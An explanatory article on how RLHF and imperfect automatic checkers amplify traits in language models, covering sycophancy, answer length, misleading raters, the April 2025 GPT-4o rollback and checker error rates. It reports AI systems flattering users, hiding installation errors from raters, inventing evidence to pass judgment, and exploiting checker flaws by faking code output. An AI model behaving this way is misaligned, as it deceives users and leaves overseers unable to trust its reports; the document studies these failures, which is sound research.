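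The researchers then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change. They sampled answers from a different model, without instructions to agree or correct, and selected among them with best-of-$N$. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on prompts with a negative one. They used the same reward model to measure the gaps and select the answers, which makes this result less surprising. But it does show that a gap measured on artificially prompted answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, but this compares only one pair of models.

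### When the trait does not grow

Optimization makes a trait rarer if answers without it earn more reward, as they did on most prompts in that experiment. Even where the reward favors the trait, the change is small if the base model almost always or almost never shows it, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. For example, a model that almost always gives the same factual answer regardless of the user's opinion has little sycophancy to amplify. Strong optimization can still make a rare trait much more common. With the same half-point advantage, a trait that appears in 0.1 percent of base answers reaches only 0.7 percent at $\beta = 4$, but 13 percent at $\beta = 10$. If the base model never produces the trait, its probability stays at zero because optimization only multiplies it, although real training algorithms can depart from this ideal.

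A few answers with very high rewards can also reverse the direction of change as optimization pressure rises. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1 point, while 99 percent of corrections earn nothing and the remaining 1 percent earn 3 points. Agreement has a much higher average reward, so it grows at first. But as $\beta$ rises, the exponential weighting increasingly favors the 3-point corrections, and above a $\beta$ of about 2.25, agreement becomes rarer than in the base model. Similarly, a few sycophantic answers with very high scores can make sycophancy more common under heavy optimization, even if its average reward is lower. A developer who measures only average rewards could therefore wrongly predict whether heavy optimization will make a model more sycophantic.

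### A penalty that cancels the growth

Shapira and colleagues also asked how to change the reward so that training does not increase sycophancy but otherwise changes as little as possible. Among all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the base model, they looked for the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF. It is the model that ordinary RLHF would produce if agreeing answers lost a fixed number of points:

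$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.5\beta}$, so $\lambda^*$ is 0.5 at every level of pressure. Subtracting half a point cancels the advantage of agreement and keeps the rate of agreement at 30 percent. If the reward already favors correction, $\lambda^*$ is zero and the reward doesn't change.

The penalty keeps sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove existing sycophancy. It also requires knowing which users are wrong and which answers agree with them. An automatic detector would make mistakes about both, and optimization could exploit those mistakes. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derived a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which prevents growth only on average. They did not train a model with either version. Penalizing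 one trait can also encourage another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a length penalty made a model overconfident.

### From slightly longer to twice as long

Length is the clearest practical example of amplification because anyone can measure it exactly. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report that the answers raters preferred in the hh-rlhf dataset averaged 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those they rejected averaged 75.7. In a dataset of summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After training on these comparisons, a model wrote answers about twice as long on average. Weaker penalties for departing from the original model produced longer answers.

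Park and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit the comparisons without training a separate reward model. In theory, DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, so the covariance result gives a rough estimate of how much longer answers will become. When differences in reward are small, the average gap in length between preferred and rejected answers is approximately the covariance between length and reward, so training should lengthen answers by about $\beta$ times that gap. Their penalties correspond to $\beta$ from 2 to 20. For hh-rlhf, with a gap of 3.9 tokens, this predicts an increase of 8 to 78 tokens, and the largest increase would double the length. The approximation becomes unreliable under strong optimization, but it shows that a barely noticeable difference in the data can produce much longer answers.

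Raters may have good reason to prefer longer answers, which can contain more information. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, therefore measured how much of RLHF's improvement depended on length. They grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. A panel of simulated raters, built from OpenAI's models, compared these models' answers with the starting model's.

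| Dataset | Source of preferences | Average length before and after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Wins with the learned reward | Wins with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | Votes on a technical forum | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. The simulated raters may themselves have favored length, so the last two columns don't show that the longer answers were better. But length can't fully explain those wins, and training for length apparently changed the content too. On two of the datasets, the models trained for length beat a procedure that picked the longest of eight ordinary answers, even though the procedure's answers were longer.

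The reward models also seem to have exaggerated the preference for length in the data. All three datasets were only slightly skewed toward longer answers, but the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the new reward model predicted only 52.6 percent of choices correctly, down from 61.5 percent. It had evidently learned little about quality apart from length. The raters' bias can therefore grow when a reward model learns from their comparisons and again when training optimizes the reward.

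More recent models show similar growth. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that the average answer from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens during RLHF. A modified reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8, so the model could improve without the extra length.

The training algorithm can also cause such growth. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites evidence that GRPO, the algorithm used in the Qwen3 experiment, lengthens answers, especially wrong ones, because of a flaw in its calculations. Not all reward models favor length, either. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model chose correct solutions to school mathematics problems over incorrect ones 84 percent of the time when the correct solution was wordy, but only 50 percent of the time when it was concise.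 A newer model had the opposite bias, choosing the correct solution 56 percent of the time when it was wordy and 81 percent of the time when it was concise.

### Traits that accompany quality

The covariance formula depends on which answers earn high rewards but not on why, so a trait can spread even if no rater likes it, as long as it tends to appear in good answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* by building a model that answered prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't, with roughly equal probability.

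GPT-4.1 then acted as the rater, ranking four answers to each prompt by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without "AI" 79 percent of the time. But in 41 percent of the resulting comparisons, only the winning answer contained the word, while in 0.1 percent only the losing answer did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, with 36 and 1.3 percent. The comparisons recorded which answer was better but not why, and the reward model learned to favor the word, scoring the answer with "AI" higher in 77 percent of otherwise similar pairs.

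Before RLHF, the model used the word in 19 percent of its answers to test prompts. After either standard reinforcement learning or DPO, it used the word in every answer. Best-of-16 sampling raised the rate from 20 to 60 percent. Answer quality also rose, so a developer who checked only overall quality would have judged the training a success. The same pattern appeared with praise for Coca-Cola, claims that one gender is superior, and expressions of a wish for self-preservation.

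In further experiments, Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the word equally good, and the word did not spread. When answers with the word were only slightly better, best-of-16 still raised its rate from 11 to 33 percent. The word also spread when they selected answers with other developers' reward models, which did not favor it, because the better answers in the sample still contained it. A biased reward model alone also raised the word's rate in two ordinary models that did not associate it with quality, from 10 to 21 percent in one and from 11 to 15 percent in the other.

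This error comes from the choice of answers to compare, since each rater correctly identified the better answer. Adding more comparisons from the same model would strengthen the association, while adding good answers without the word would weaken it. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the association, and it is an open question whether harmful traits accompany quality this closely in ordinary models.

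### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters often judge a task without seeing everything the model did. For example, an AI agent may run hundreds of commands and then present a short report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF rewards in this situation, assuming that the rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the expected value of the outcome under that belief. A reward learned from such ratings measures how good the outcome looks to the rater.

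The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. When the log shows no error, the rater can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched system 0. If the rater thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a clean log means an untouched system, she values a clean log at −0.5. A failed installation with a visible error gets −5, so hiding the error earns 4.5 extra points without improving anything. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one about 99 percent of the time.

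Lang, Foote and colleagues define two errors for each course of events. Overestimation is the amount by which the outcome looks better than it is, and underestimation the amount by which it looks worse. For any model,

$$\text{average apparent value} - \text{average true value} = \text{average overestimation} - \text{average underestimation}$$

If the model that looks best differs in value from the model that is truly best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

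The paper calls the first possibility "deceptive inflation", a term that does not imply intent. The hidden error is an example. The second, "overjustification", occurs when a model sacrifices real value to show the rater that it is doing well, for example by filling a log with unnecessary detail. Informing the rater is a problem only when the model gives up more value than the information is worth.

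The robot hand that moved in front of the camera is an example of the first category. Apparent and true value would match if raters knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly, but such raters would have little need to watch it. An algorithm given the raters' beliefs after each observation could sometimes correct for what they missed. In other cases, two outcomes of different value look identical, and no number of ratings can show which is better.

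### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

If raters check only part of an answer, training could teach a model to put its mistakes where they don't look. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the text in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Raters earned more for correct judgments.

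For the story questions, one reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with a few simple tests. RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three cases.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers people judged correct | Mistaken judgments | Wrong answers that people accepted |
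|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it failed. After RLHF, the model more often invented evidence or quoted selectively from the stories. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

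A later examination of the code cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the training program had cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never received the stories. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward could not measure whether it had, so persuasion was almost the only thing left to improve. In a repeat of the training, the model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. About a third of the programming problems were also incomplete.

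Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories and a newer language model, which they let reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. With the newer model but the old, shortened stories, accuracy remained close to chance, so shortening the stories explains much of the original failure to improve. They did not have enough computing time to test the other two cases, and they did not repeat the study with human judges.

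Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts, and that their own team had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model to represent raters who have no time to check long sources. This is a reasonable situation to study, but the original paper presented its methods as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions.

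The human measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. They are good evidence that optimization can make errors more convincing when the reward is assigned without the information needed to check the facts, as the theory of partial observation predicts. They provide little evidence of how often this happens when that information is available to both the model and the reward. The criticism affects the programming result less because most of those problems were complete, but nobody has rerun the experiment with the faults corrected.

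### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, at that time the main model behind ChatGPT. The company said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It rolled out the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it had judged the model's behavior unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

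OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Its training combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

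OpenAI was less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial separately but may have contributed to sycophancy in combination. It believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In its shorter initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had been more definite, saying that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

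Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, or gives figures for sycophancy before and after. The explanation fits the covariance result well. If users reward agreement slightly more often than correction, giving their ratings more weight will make agreement more common. But the other changes could have had the same effect, and outsiders don't have the data to separate their effects.

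The failure to detect the problem is easier to explain. OpenAI's trial with a small group of users measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. The trial therefore checked whether the model pleased users, which training had already rewarded it for doing. If users preferred agreeable answers, that preference would have improved the model's results in both training and the trial.

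## What happens when the automatic checker in reinforcement learning is systematically wrong?

Automatic checkers avoid raters' biases but usually repeat their own mistakes in the same way each time. A model that writes thousands of practice answers has many chances to come across a mistake that earns reward. The damage depends more on the kind of mistake than on how common it is.

### How often checkers are wrong

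Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and their effects on training. Checkers that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one reviewed study, *From Accuracy to Robustness*, at least 99 percent of the mathematics answers these checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. Another study, *TinyV*, examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5 percent were correct. Most of these differed from the key in language, formatting or notation.

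A checker's settings can greatly affect how many correct answers it rejects. *Where the Verifier Fails* tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently. The strictest accepted 53.8 percent of them and the most lenient 95.2 percent. The audit also found that a checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

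Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs. When researchers expanded the test suite of the programming benchmark HumanEval 80-fold, models' measured success rates fell by up to 29 percent. For 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an automated search found an incorrect repair that passed the tests. Adding tests can cause the opposite error. In the same study, 62 percent of the additional tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the correct repair.

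AI judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, one study that Gupta and Joshi review measured a false positive rate of 33.6 percent and a false negative rate of 16.2 percent for a language-model judge. A rule-based checker had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10.4 percent. One exception is a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39 percent of right ones. Many judges also have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit. Researchers have found responses that contain no solution but that judges approve. Average false positive rates on these responses range from 6 percent for one judge to 81 percent for another, and larger judges are not reliably safer.

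### How random errors weaken the learning signal

A single number, known to statisticians as Youden's index, summarizes how well a checker separates right answers from wrong ones:

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

Suppose a checker accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 30 percent of right ones. Right answers then receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong answers receive 0.2. The gap, which equals $J$, is 0.5. A perfect checker would produce a gap of 1, so the errors halve the signal.

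Only the gap matters because training compares answers with one another. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers to each question, and each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards in the group}}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the average reward removes any reward that right and wrong answers both receive. The effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on how often the model is right. If it is right half the time, the errors leave the standard deviation at about 0.5, and the signal halves. If it is right only 10 percent of the time, the errors raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.43, and the signal falls to about a third of its error-free size.

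*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what this implies for a whole training run, assuming that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers steadily shrinks. If $J$ is zero, the share doesn't change systematically, and if $J$ is negative, it grows until wrong answers dominate. So as long as $J$ is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change where the model ends up. With $J = 0.5$, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would with an error-free checker.

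In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the checker's verdicts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of test problems on its first try.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
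| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matched the theory in every row. But training stopped after 1,410 steps, before any of the noisy runs had caught up, so the experiment doesn't show whether they eventually would. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. This may be partly because false positives raise the standard deviation of the rewards more than false negatives do when most answers are wrong.

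Even the theory predicts a lasting loss of accuracy if training penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior, as RLHF usually does. Random errors weaken the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the model settles at a lower accuracy, and longer training does not raise it.

The effect of errors with the same $J$ can also depend on how they are grouped. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simple Python problems and flipped 10 percent of the verdicts. The best score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 when each flip reversed the verdicts on all the answers to a question, and 0.864 when flips affected individual answers. Reversing a whole group turns every advantage into its negative, so with 10 percent of groups reversed, 80 percent of the signal remains on average. Individual flips change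 the order of answers within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation can distort the signal further. Only two runs used individual flips, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Four outcomes on an arithmetic task

Real checkers' errors often depend on some feature of the answer, which a model can learn to produce or avoid. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors by adding them to a perfect checker. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps, and at each step the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. The faulty checker assigned the rewards, while the perfect one measured the model's accuracy.

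Some errors flipped the checker's verdict at random. Others were systematic false negatives, such as rejecting correct answers that contained a common symbol for displaying formulas. The systematic false positives accepted either answers close to the correct number or any answer containing a particular word.

Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. In the ideal case, the checker makes essentially no errors. In a delayed run, true accuracy lags behind the ideal but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, accuracy improves but levels off well below the ideal. In a collapse, it eventually falls. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly on one try.

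| Checker used in training | Outcome | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect | Ideal | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | Delayed | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | Delayed | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that contain the formula symbol | Delayed | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the correct number | Plateau | 69.2 | 54.3 |
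| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Collapse | 0.6 | 2.0 |

"Delayed" is a generous description of OLMo's result with random false negatives, since it was still 13.5 points below the ideal when training ended.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English, so its false negative rate was close to 100 percent at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. Models can't always avoid these errors, though. If a checker rejects every answer to some type of question, the model can't learn from those questions.

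When the checker wrongly accepted nearly correct answers, learning stopped for a different reason. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave. All four answers to a question then usually earned the same reward, so their advantages were zero.

No one could have predicted the collapse from $J$. The "python" checker never rejected a right answer, so its $J$ could not fall below zero, and according to the theory for random errors, accuracy could stall but not decline. The theory fails here because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn reward, whereas this checker always rewarded one kind of wrong answer.

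### Why one word was worse than another

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. Rewarding "python" taught them to write computer code they had no way of running and make up its output, instead of doing the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with "conditional advantage", the average true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger $t$:

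$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that answer $i$ would receive from a perfect checker. Suppose two of four answers to a question are correct. The correct answers have a true advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average.

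To test the idea, the researchers trained OLMo 51 times, each time rewarding a different three-token phrase that already appeared in 5 to 15 percent of its answers. Four of the runs show the general pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of original answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
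| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread along with correct reasoning, and accuracy plateaued. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the less frequent ones tended to disappear before they did much harm, while the more frequent ones caused collapse. After the model learned to produce "reason step by", it kept repeating the instructions instead of answering.

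The damage a checker error does depends on the model being trained. An instruction-trained Qwen model never wrote "python", so the checker error triggered by that word had no effect on it. But accepting nearly correct answers, which led to a plateau in the original experiments, made this model collapse at almost every tolerance tested. The researchers suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to make it improve.

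These were artificial errors on a simple task, and real checkers can have several interacting faults. The pattern still held across repeated runs, several training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### A narrower tolerance that did more harm

A checker that accepts answers within 10 percent of the correct number allows both overestimates and underestimates. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting errors in only one direction, which halved the range of wrong answers that could earn reward. This lowered the initial false positive rate, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

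The researchers' explanation is that one-sided tolerance pushes a model to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and a model's answers are spread evenly within 5 of the number it aims for. If the checker accepts 90 to 110, aiming for 100 always earns the reward, so the model gains nothing by aiming elsewhere. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, aiming for 100 earns the reward half the time and aiming for 105 earns it every time, so training favors a consistent overestimate.

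This simplified example probably exaggerates how smoothly a language model can shift its answers, but it shows why a developer can't choose between checkers by initial error rate alone. The two-sided checker makes more mistakes, but its accepted range is centered on the correct answer.

### Occasional use of a perfect checker

If perfect checking is possible but expensive, a developer might use it for only some of the training. Egashira and colleagues tried alternating between the faulty and perfect checkers. Using the perfect one at every tenth step was enough to turn plateaus into delays. With the "python" error, this only slowed the model's collapse, but using the perfect checker at every second step prevented it.

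In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything and no longer provided a useful signal, so the models learned almost entirely from the steps with the perfect checker. This works when the trigger can coexist with a correct answer. A developer who monitored only the faulty checker would still see a false positive rate near 100 percent, even though the model was improving.

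### Are noisy rewards harmless or destructive?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported that a model can learn well even when a large share of its rewards are wrong. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random 40 percent of questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5 percent to a peak of 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with all rewards correct. Training failed when they reversed the rewards for 50 percent of questions, where $J$ is zero. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a very different conclusion, mainly because they studied a different kind of error.

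An earlier study reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answer keys did almost as well as one trained on correct keys. The supposedly wrong keys were a model's own answers that a checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of them and found that eight were correct. They then rechecked the whole dataset with stronger language models and some manual review, and excluded 16.4 percent of the examples. The earlier result had depended partly on correct answers that the checker had marked wrong.

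On the cleaned dataset, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained with only wrong keys than when trained with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other mathematics benchmarks. The drop in accuracy grew with the proportion of wrong keys, from an average of 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 points at 100 percent. Zhu and Kang also studied real human errors in a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 examples, and five models trained on the corrected version were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the original.

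A wrong answer key does more harm than randomly flipped rewards if it contains a mistake that the model already tends to make. Suppose 40 percent of the model's wrong answers to a question match the key. The checker accepts those and rejects every right answer, so $J$ for that question is −0.4. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned 149 percent more reward on average from the wrong keys than from the correct ones, because it already favored the wrong keys' answers. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards regardless of the questions' content. With 40 percent of rewards flipped, $J$ was 0.2, so right answers still earned more reward on average.

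That explanation is incomplete, because a model can also improve without any information about which answers are correct. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen for using phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored its answers. It reached a peak of 70.2 percent on MATH-500. Most of the rise from 5 percent therefore did not require accurate rewards, and the model probably already had much of the ability. By this comparison, accurate rewards added 5.6 points and flipping 40 percent of them removed 3.8 of those points, which makes the model's tolerance of flipped rewards look much less impressive. The proportion is rough, because these are peak scores and the model trained on phrases later got worse.

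Similarly, Zhu and Kang's model did about as well with entirely wrong keys as with a reward just for putting its answer in the required format. But when they used random numbers as keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the original model's. The theory of random errors doesn't explain this, because a key that almost never matches an answer should provide almost no signal in either direction.

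Tolerance of wrong rewards also depends on the starting model. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B tolerated flipped rewards much less than Qwen did, and Gupta and Joshi note that it collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Llama's performance on mathematics deteriorated when at least half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen's on graph problems, which rarely appear in pretraining data. Llama's training reward rose similarly however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing the labels. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports that models tolerate wrong rewards best on tasks they can already do well.

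Some of Qwen's apparent tolerance may come from having seen the test questions. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6 percent of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent. On a new benchmark that neither model could have memorized, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Other researchers attribute the gains from random rewards to details of the training algorithm or to the model's general strength, and the question remains open.

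At low error rates, the two sides differ less than their titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues found an average loss of less than 1 point when 20 percent of groups had reversed verdicts, with a confidence interval that included losses of up to 2.9 points. Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points when 10 percent of keys were wrong, which is within that range.

### Error rates that change during training

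A checker's error rates depend on the answers it receives, so they can change even if the checker stays the same. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are right, 784 are wrong in ways the checker catches, and 16 are wrong in a way it always accepts. The false positive rate is 16 out of 800, or 2 percent. Suppose training then makes every rewarded answer 50 times as likely relative to the others. About 86 percent of answers will now be right, 7 percent will be wrong in ways the checker catches, and 7 percent will be wrong in the way it accepts. The false positive rate will have risen to about 50 percent because training removed most of the mistakes that the checker could catch.

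This calculation treats each answer separately, but real training can make the problem worse. The correct number differs from one arithmetic question to the next, while "python" earns reward on all of them. A model that learns to write "python" on a few questions can start doing it on the rest, including those it would otherwise have answered correctly.

Plesner and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model using a small AI judge that predicted whether programs would pass their tests. The scores the judge gave kept rising while the model's results on the actual tests fell from a peak of 0.704 to 0.652. With a larger judge, the results peaked at 0.871 and declined only slightly. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges scored training problems while the actual tests used separate problems, so the comparison does not show exactly what went wrong.

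A judge that performs better on a fixed set of answers can be a worse source of rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, *From Accuracy to Robustness* found this problem in a specially trained AI judge, whose rewards diverged from true correctness at around step 450. *Variation in Verification* measured how often a judge without an answer key caught wrong answers. The rate fell from 68 to 17 percent as the models writing the answers became stronger, probably because stronger models make more plausible mistakes. That study compared different models without training any, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how much initial tests understate exploitable errors during training.

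False positives don't always spread during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a model with programming tests that wrongly accepted some programs. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but had almost no effect on accuracy on separate problems. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, apparently because the model never found a reliable way to produce them. To distinguish this case from the harmful ones, a developer has to check samples of the model's own answers throughout training, using a more reliable method than the checker that assigns the rewards.

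## How can error rates be estimated from agreement when nobody knows the right answers?

A developer who cannot reliably check an instrument can still compare several fallible instruments with one another. When two raters disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. With three or more raters, the pattern of disagreement can show how often each one is wrong, provided their errors are unrelated. A quantity is called identifiable if the available data can determine it under stated assumptions. Random errors and differences between instruments are often identifiable without an answer key, but a bias that all the instruments share is not.

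### Three raters and no answer key

Suppose three raters each label the same answers as correct or incorrect. Rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, whichever label is the true one, and the raters' mistakes are independent. Raters $i$ and $j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a product:

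$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

The quantity $2p_i - 1$ is the rater's margin over chance. It is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Three raters form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown margins. Multiplying the two equations that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third leaves only the square of her margin:

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

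Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of items, raters 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and raters 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The left sides of the three equations are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of rater 1's margin is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so her margin is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90 percent. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80 percent for rater 2 and 70 percent for rater 3. Two raters would not have been enough, because an agreement rate of 74 percent fits accuracies of 90 and 80 percent, 100 and 74 percent, or about 85 percent each.

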